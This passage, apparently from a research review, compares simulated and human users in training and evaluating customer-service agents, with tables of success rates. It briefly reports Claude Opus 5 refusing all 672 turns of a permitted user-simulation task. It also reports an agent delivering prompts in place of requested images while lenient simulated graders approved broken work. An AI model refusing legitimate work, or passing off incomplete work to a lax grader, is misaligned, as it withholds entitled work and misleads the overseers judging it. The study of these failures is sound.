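*MIMESIS* also gives evidence that general models make unrealistically easy users. It tested one agent, GPT-5.5, on τ-bench, the earlier version of τ²-bench, and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. Two small Qwen3.5 models without special training as users were too difficult, and the agent's success rate with them was about 15 and 16 points lower than with real users.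 With simulators trained for the role, its success rate was always within 10.3 points of the human figure.

An agent makes fewer mistakes with an easy user, so it has less to learn from. GRPO compares conversations within a group, so a group in which every conversation succeeds has no effect on the policy. With groups of eight, as in this study, every conversation succeeds in about 3% of groups if each has a 64% chance of success (0.64⁸), and in about 23% if each has an 83% chance. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the actual shares would be different, but the share of groups with no effect grows quickly as users become easier.

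A simulator could match the overall success rate seen with real users while making easy tasks too hard and hard tasks too easy. The researchers therefore compared success with simulated and real users within groups of similarly difficult tasks. The average gap was 6.9 percentage points for the larger MIMESIS, 13.5 for Osim-8B and 18.8 for GPT-5.5. Between human annotators, it was 8.1.

A simulated user can have the right level of difficulty overall but be difficult in ways that real users are not. In one τ-bench scenario, a customer who dislikes sharing personal details wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. The real participant asked why the shop needed his name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details without objecting. The smaller MIMESIS hesitated and then cooperated, but the larger one kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer.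 An agent trained only with the larger one might learn to transfer such customers early, when a short explanation would have satisfied a real person.

### Searching for less cooperative users

A persona search, like the one in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, can also widen a simulator's range without retraining it. The search scores each version of the persona-writing program on human-likeness and coverage. Both scores rely on 19 measurements of the user's messages, such as length, politeness and how many details appear in the first message. Human-likeness is the probability that the user is a person, as estimated by a classifier trained on real and simulated conversations.

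Coverage compares a set of personas with a collection of real conversations. Let D be the average distance from each real conversation to the nearest persona's, plus the average distance in the other direction. Let d be the average distance between two real conversations. Then

coverage = max(0, 1 − D/2d).

The first part of D penalises a program that produces only angry customers, because polite real customers would have no persona near them. The second penalises personas that resemble no real customer. On retail tasks with a Qwen model as the user, the search raised human-likeness from 0.11 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60. Real users scored 0.95 and 0.61. In a blind test, 16 annotators judged the persona-driven user to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator and 80.0% for real people.

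The search had started from difficult traits, so it might have found difficult customers only because the researchers had put them there. To check, they reran it starting with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users. The resulting personas were at least as human-like and covered slightly more of the real behaviour. This answers the objection for the simulator, but the researchers didn't train an agent with these personas.

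For the agents they did train, the 17% relative gain on retail tasks is small in absolute terms. The scores are consistent with each agent attempting each of the 40 test tasks once with each of the four difficult customers. If so, the agent trained only with the standard user succeeded in 34 of 160 conversations, and the one trained with personas as well succeeded in 40. Five of the six extra successes came with the confused customer, who keeps second-guessing earlier decisions. The two agents scored the same with the incoherent and impatient customers.

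The researchers also tested both agents with 36 people, who held 239 customer-service chats. The agent trained with personas completed 36.4% of the tasks and the other agent 29.5%. If the chats are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 6.9-point difference runs from about −5 to +19 points. A comparison within tasks gave a larger effect, with about twice the odds of success for the agent trained with personas. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of that agent's chats and 18.6% of the other's. A language model partly steered the participants' behavior by showing them cards with details to mention and hints about what their character might feel.

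Researchers can search for the hardest plausible simulated user instead of the most realistic one. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes a search for the tactics that make an agent fail at a particular task. The simulated user must still give all the information the agent needs, and language-model judges discard conversations in which it doesn't. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the estimated chance that Gemini 3.8 Flash would succeed four times out of four was 32% with a standard user, between 14% and 39% with each of four hand-designed difficult users, and 10% with the adversarial user.

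Sharma and colleagues used these users only for testing. They needed up to 20 conversations per task to find the tactics, which exploit the weaknesses of one agent. A developer who wanted to train with such users would have to repeat the search as the agent improved.

### Training the simulator against a detector

Before language models became the usual simulated users, Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*, tried to make a small neural simulator more varied. Training normally maximises the probability of the recorded replies, which can make such a simulator too predictable. They added a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a reply came from a real user. That probability is the simulator's reward. Both networks keep learning, so the simulator has to find new ways to produce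 replies that the discriminator rates as real.

The researchers built seven restaurant-search simulators: two with standard training, four with adversarial training and one that followed an agenda. They trained five agents with each simulator and tested every agent in 1,000 conversations with each of the seven. The table compares the best simulator of each kind, with success rates in per cent.

| Agents trained with | Average over six neural simulators | Agenda-based simulator | Reported overall score |
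|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural | 76.4 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Adversarial neural | 77.2 | 88.7 | 82.9 |
| Agenda-based | 75.1 | 96.7 | 85.9 |

Adversarial training reduced the transfer loss on the agenda-based simulator from 24.0 to 8.0 points but made almost no difference with the neural simulators. Because the agenda-based simulator counts for half of the overall score, it accounts for nearly all of the reported 8.3-point improvement. If all seven simulators counted equally, the lead over standard training would shrink to 2.9 points, and agents trained with the adversarial simulator would narrowly overtake those trained with the agenda-based one. Keizer and colleagues also warn that their agenda-based simulator can get stuck in endless loops, which may exaggerate the differences between agents.

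The best adversarial simulator predicted real users' replies less accurately than the standard one, with an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 34.0 against 49.5, but its replies were more varied. Variety alone doesn't explain its success, because the other three adversarial simulators were also more varied than the standard ones, and two of them produced the worst agents in the study. Adversarial training averaged 72.2% across all its versions, against 72.1% for standard training. The researchers needed a cross-simulator table to identify the one very good simulator that adversarial training produced.

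People reported similar success with all three kinds of agent. In about 200 spoken conversations per kind, they said they got all the information they wanted 88.2% of the time with the adversarially trained agents, 86.6% with the standard ones and 88.5% with the agenda-trained ones. The 16-point gap on the agenda-based simulator shrank to less than 2 points with human users, which could easily be due to chance.

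### One simulator or several?

The two remedies overlap. If a simulator draws a persona z at random for each conversation, the goal of training is the policy with the highest average J(p; u_z) over all personas. An ensemble has the same objective, with whole simulators in place of personas. But the personas all run on one language model and share its weaknesses, while simulators built by different groups with different methods and data are less likely to make the same mistakes.

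Improving one simulator can add behaviour that no existing simulator shows, which combining them cannot do. No mixture of the three Cambridge simulators would have taught an agent to ask fewer questions at once. Someone had to notice that agents asked too many and build a simulated user who objects. MIMESIS's 13 behaviours are an attempt to do this systematically, but they come from people chatting with AI assistants and may not include everything that customers of a shop or an airline do.

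An ensemble offers more protection when developers don't know which behaviours are missing, because it doesn't need a list of them, only members that fail in different ways. In the restaurant experiments by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble did far better than a simulator picked at random but only slightly better than the best one. A developer who can identify the best simulator in advance therefore gains little from an ensemble, but none of the realism measures has reliably identified it. The highest-rated simulator in Shi and colleagues' study and the most accurate ones in Keizer and colleagues' study didn't train the best agents.

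Building a good simulator takes a lot of computation. The first stage of training the larger MIMESIS took almost five days on 32 A100 processors, before any reinforcement learning. The persona search takes much less, with no more than about 3,500 conversations for scoring candidates, but it needs recordings of real users in the same field. An ensemble of existing models takes little work to assemble and needn't lengthen training. The agent in the MIMESIS study practised in about 51,000 conversations, which several simulators could have shared. Developers would still have to check each simulator in the ensemble for defects.

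The main risk of relying on one simulator is that its errors go undetected. In *LOGIGEN*, the agent trained with a predictable user seemed to perform very well until GPT-4.1 played the customer. The risk grows if the simulator also grades the agent, as in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), which takes the reward from the simulated user instead of an external judge. A simulator that is too easily satisfied would then both create bad habits in the agent and reward them.

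The MIMESIS researchers found such an error in their own tests. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in the persuasion environment on all 672 turns they examined, and the program gave every agent a score of zero. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the same instructions, which showed that the simulator, not the agents, had caused the zeros. Even a developer who trains with a single simulator therefore needs others for testing.

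## Does a good cross-simulator result predict success with people?

A good cross-simulator result predicts success with people only roughly. Three research teams tested simulator-trained agents with unfamiliar simulators and with people. In two of the trials, average scores across several simulators ranked the agents much as people did, while scores with the agents' own training simulators were nearly useless. In the third, the cross-simulator test correctly identified the better training simulator. But none of the tests predicted how large the differences between agents would be with people, and a high average can't rule out a weakness that none of the simulators in the test exposes.

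### What a failure or a pass implies

As in the booking example, a large transfer loss on simulator B matters in practice only if enough people behave like B. Developers can often check whether they do, because transcripts of the failed dialogues show which habit caused the failure. In the 2005 Cambridge study, the agent failed when simulated users ignored its implicit confirmations, and recordings of real callers showed that people often ignore them too. A pass doesn't give developers a particular habit to check. It means that the agent can handle whatever the test simulators do differently from the training simulator, which may be very little.

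Suppose that in any one conversation a person behaves either like one of K test simulators or in some way that none of them does. The agent's success rate S with people is then

S(people) = w₁S(u₁) + … + w_K S(u_K) + w₀S(other),

where the weights are the shares of conversations of each kind and add up to 1. A cross-simulator table supplies the success rates S(u₁) to S(u_K), but neither the weights nor the last term. If a fifth of conversations fall outside the simulators' range, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time with every simulator could succeed with people anywhere between 76% and 96% of the time. For an agent that scores 85% with every simulator, the range is 68% to 88%, so the second agent could still be the better one for people.

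### Seven restaurant agents and five volunteers

Liu and colleagues tested seven of their restaurant agents with five unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer received ten goals and pursued each one with all seven agents, which gave 50 conversations per agent. An agent succeeded if it understood the goal and supplied everything the volunteer asked for. The volunteers also checked whether each of the agent's actions fitted what they had just said.

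The table compares the human results with the matched scores and the averages over all seven simulators, in per cent. Agents trained with an ensemble have no single matched score.

| Agent trained with | Matched score | Average over seven simulators | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, retrieval | 90.0 | 91.7 | 84 |
| Agenda, templates | 97.5 | 81.4 | 76 |
| GPT | 82.0 | 76.6 | 58 |
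| Corpus, templates | 99.0 | 63.6 | 34 |
| Ensemble, merged | – | 90.0 | 90 |
| Ensemble, uniform | – | 92.4 | 92 |
| Ensemble, adaptive | – | 92.9 | 92 |

The agent with the highest matched score was by far the worst with people. Among the four agents trained with a single simulator, the seven-simulator average gives exactly the human order. The rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

measures this, where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For the average, it is 1. For the matched score, the rank differences are 2, 0, 1 and 3, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 14/60 = −0.4.

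Liu and colleagues did not calculate these correlations, which rest on four agents with 50 human conversations each. A score unrelated to human success would match the human order of all four agents by chance one time in 24. The human order is also partly uncertain, because the top two agents are only four successful conversations apart. It is much more certain that the agent trained with the corpus-based simulator comes last, because it is 24 points behind the next agent.

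The average also depends on which simulators it includes. On the three simulators that Liu and colleagues held out, the GPT-trained agent averages 81.8%, slightly more than the 80.7% of the agent trained with the agenda and templates. But people succeeded 58% of the time with the GPT-trained agent and 76% with the other. Because the held-out average reverses the order of these two agents, its rank correlation with success with people is 0.8. Two of the three simulators learned from a corpus, and agents can all do well with such simulators even if their success with people is quite different. Success rates on the agenda-based simulator with retrieval (90.0%, 54.0%, 51.5% and 23.0%) are enough on their own to put the agents in the same order as success with people. A developer could not have known beforehand which simulator would be this informative.

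Liu and colleagues conclude that the ensemble-trained agents largely outperform the others with people. Their lead over the best single-simulator agent, 92% against 84%, is only four conversations. If the conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +21 points. The volunteers used the same goals with every agent, which makes the comparison more precise, but still not enough to rule out chance. In the most favourable case, the ensemble-trained agent succeeded with every goal that the other agent did and with four more. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would still occur one time in eight.

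### A larger trial with a different result

Shi and colleagues had earlier tested their six agents with 100 crowd workers each. The workers then reported whether the agent had solved their problem, with "yes" counted as 1, "partially" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The matched scores in the table come from 100 conversations at the end of training, so they differ slightly from those in the cross-simulator table. All figures are in per cent.

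| Agent trained with | Matched score | Average over six simulators | Problem solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, retrieval | 92.5 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Agenda, generation | 98.0 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| Corpus, retrieval | 96.5 | 57.3 | 82.3 |
| Agenda, templates | 98.3 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Corpus, templates | 97.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Corpus, end-to-end | 79.8 | 46.1 | 60.7 |

The average again predicted the human results much better than the matched score did, with a rank correlation, calculated from these figures, of 0.83 compared with 0.14. An unrelated score would reach 0.83 or more about 3% of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that the agent trained with the agenda and retrieval came first both in the table and with people. Its matched score was only the fifth best. The average's main error was on the corpus-based agent with retrieval, which came fifth by average and third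 with people. However, the human scores for third, fourth and fifth place are so close that their order could be due to chance.

The workers also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the average correlated even more strongly with these ratings (rank correlation 0.94). The two agents trained with corpus-based simulators, one using retrieval and the other templates, solved similar shares of problems but received ratings of 4.23 and 3.87.

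The table ranked the agents mostly in the right order, but it made the corpus-trained agents look much weaker than they were with people. The agent trained with corpus planning and templates succeeded in 93.5% of conversations with the three corpus-based simulators and 29.7% with the three agenda-based ones. It succeeded in 78.1% with people, as it would if about three quarters of them behaved like the corpus-based simulators and a quarter like the agenda-based ones. The plain average predicts only 61.6% because it weights the two groups equally.

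In the later trial, an agent trained on the same simulator succeeded in only 34% of its conversations with volunteers. That figure would require more than nine in ten volunteers to behave like the agenda-based simulators. No single set of weights fits both trials, and the 44-point difference between them is far too large to be due to chance.

The definition of success probably explains part of the difference. A crowd worker who got a suitable restaurant could call the problem solved even if the agent had answered one question badly, whereas the volunteers checked each action. But a stricter standard should have lowered every agent's score, and the agents trained with the agenda-based simulators using templates and retrieval scored only 5 to 7 points lower in the second trial. The volunteers' goals may also have more often required kinds of request that the corpus-trained agent had rarely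 practised. Testing this would require the human results by type of goal, which neither paper reports.

### A correct direction and a much smaller gap

Kreyssig and colleagues ran the largest of the three trials, with 1,000 spoken conversations. Crowd workers talked to one of four randomly assigned agents to find a restaurant, then judged whether the conversation had succeeded. For each training simulator, the researchers chose the agent that had done best when tested with the neural simulator and the one that had done best when tested with the agenda-based simulator. The table gives success rates in per cent.

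| Agent trained with | Chosen for its result with | Score with that simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | Neural | 98.0 | 91.8 |
| Neural | Agenda-based | 99.9 | 93.4 |
| Agenda-based | Neural | 71.5 | 90.0 |
| Agenda-based | Agenda-based | 99.9 | 88.5 |

The cross-simulator test had favoured training with the neural simulator, and both agents trained that way did better with people. Together they succeeded in 92.6% of conversations, against 89.3% for the other two. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −0.2 to 6.9 points, so it barely includes zero.

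Kreyssig and colleagues also found that, for each training simulator, the agent chosen for its result with the other simulator did better with people. They saw this as further evidence of overfitting. It is plausible that cross-simulator results predict success with people, and this would help developers choose among agents, but the differences are only 1.6 and 1.5 points. With 250 conversations per agent, both could easily be chance. The most successful agent also trained for only 1,000 conversations, while the other three trained for 4,000, so its advantage over the other neural-trained agent might come from stopping earlier.

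The third agent in the table failed in more than a quarter of its conversations with the neural simulator, but in only a tenth of those with people. People may have rephrased a request when the agent misunderstood it, while the neural simulator may have continued in a way the agent couldn't handle. The tasks also differed. Simulated users sometimes had to change a request because no suitable restaurant existed, but people never had to, because all their goals were achievable.

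The next table compares the gaps in the three trials, in percentage points. For Kreyssig and colleagues, the simulated figures are averages over all five agents trained with each simulator for 4,000 conversations, and the human figures cover the four agents in the trial.

| Trial | Training simulators compared | Lead in average simulator score | Lead with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Agenda with retrieval over corpus with templates | 28.1 | 50.0 |
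| Shi and colleagues | Agenda with retrieval over corpus with templates | 31.9 | 12.5 |
| Kreyssig and colleagues | Neural over agenda-based | 22.8 | 3.4 |

Agents with similar leads in simulation led by 3 to 50 points with people. In the study by Keizer and colleagues, a 16-point gap on the agenda-based simulator shrank to less than 2 points with callers. Two simulators both showed an improvement of about 12 points in the agents of Suh and colleagues, but the people who tried the agents did not notice it. Suh and colleagues still suggest cross-simulator testing as a practical proxy for success with people. The trials support using it to decide which of two agents to try first, at least when the simulated gap is large.

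Detecting small differences requires large human trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 84% and 92%, a developer would need about 250 conversations per agent. For the 3.4-point difference in the spoken trial, the developer would need about 1,150 per agent.

### Correlations across existing systems

Studies of other dialogue systems also found a moderate to strong link between simulated and human results. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020) reports correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6 for most of the systems it tested, and recommends simulation as a valid alternative to costly human evaluation. But a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation, and most systems did worse with people than with the simulator, including one whose success rate fell from 40.4% to 14%.

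*DIAL* (2025) found a closer match. Across 14 chatbot configurations, the rate of problems in simulated conversations correlated at 0.83 with the rate in real ones. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.53 to 0.95, because there were so few configurations, and 0.83 was the result for the best of several simulators. Some of the others also had strong correlations, and the paper suggests combining several simulators to reduce noise.

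Neither result necessarily applies to agents trained with the simulator that tests them. A simulator that fails to penalise a fault may still rank existing chatbots accurately if few of them have it. But reinforcement learning can make that fault common if it raises the reward. The four restaurant agents show how badly this can distort a ranking. Testing with several simulators helps only if at least one of them penalises the fault.

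### What language-model users have in common

Modern simulators can share faults even when different companies built their underlying models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model users with 451 people. The people role-played shop or airline customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three people per task, and everyone talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2.

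The researchers measured how often simulated and real users did certain things, such as writing very short messages or expressing uncertainty. If the simulated rate is M and the human rate H, the agreement is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives an agreement score of 7 out of 100. The overall index combines such measures with how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rate and the users' survey answers. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

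The general models tended to err in the same direction. They were more polite and more uniform than people, gave more information at the start, and were less likely to push back when something went wrong. In one task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed the exact item and order number, and finished in three. An agent that relies on such complete answers could do well with several general models and still struggle with the person. Similarly, all three simulators in 2005 accepted four questions at once.

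The study shows where a cross-simulator test could miss overfitting, but it doesn't measure overfitting, because GPT-5.2 was not trained with any of these simulators. Most general models made the agent look more successful than it was with people, as the MIMESIS researchers also found. Four models trained specifically to imitate people made it look less successful, which Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to trouble following complex instructions. An average over both kinds could come close to the agent's success rate with people simply because their errors cancel out.

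Prompting a simulator to show the missing behaviour does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, acting as the user, to reveal details gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Adding this simulated user to a cross-simulator test would increase variety without improving realism.

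Training can remove some of the shared faults. On this benchmark's measure of how users react to the agent, a simulator from *ODYSSIM* scored 93.2, almost the same as people. The measure counts words that signal emotion, blame or a change of plan, wherever they occur in the conversation. A simulator could score well while complaining at the wrong moments, and testing an agent with it could miss mistakes that would annoy a real customer.

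Tests with different simulators can also share the flaws of a single scoring rule. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward on τ-bench to be successful, and 33% of those that earned one to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either the participants or the benchmark could be wrong in these cases, since customers can misjudge whether a refund went through and some of the benchmark's tasks have known errors. But changing the simulated user won't reveal what the rule leaves out, just as it won't reveal a shared judge's preferences. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement among simulators can make a result more credible but can't replace testing with people. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking holds.

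### Approval for work that doesn't exist

In longer projects, a simulated user also has to inspect the agent's work. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe how the same simulated user asked two agents for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. One agent produced both images. The other wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator and delivered no files. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

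An agent trained with this user would have little reason to make the images. A second lenient simulator would not expose the problem, and realism checks may not keep such simulators out of the test. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, including favouritism towards one agent and approval of broken work. Each of the four existing evaluation suites detected at most six of them, and some overall scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work.

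They also compared six simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The best simulator had a Kendall correlation of 0.67. Kendall correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so without ties the best simulator put 30 in the right order and 6 in the wrong one. A different simulator was the most faithful to individual users' goals, requirements and style, so choosing a simulator by faithfulness would have given a less accurate ranking of the agents.

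MIMESIS-9B was the worst of the six at ranking agents. It had access to the agent's text but not to the finished files, which may have put it at a disadvantage. A simulator that ranks agents poorly may still train good ones. But the low score is a reason not to treat *MIMESIS*'s success with nine unfamiliar simulators as a substitute for a human trial, which its researchers did not run.

### Success with which people?

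The weights in the earlier formula also differ between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues gave participants 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or older, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although this age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

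GPT-4o also simulated speakers of African American Vernacular English less accurately than speakers of Standard American English. Averaged over six levels of task difficulty, the gap between the agent's success with simulated and real users was 20.3 points for the former and 11.7 for the latter. A simulator that looks fairly accurate in a trial with one group can therefore mislead developers about another.

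Failure in simulation didn't always mean failure with people either. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with American participants. Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers had selected these tasks for their poor results and the agent could have failed all five attempts by bad luck. But selection and luck can't explain why simulation overestimated success on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, which is close to the average for the whole set. On those tasks, the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of the participants.
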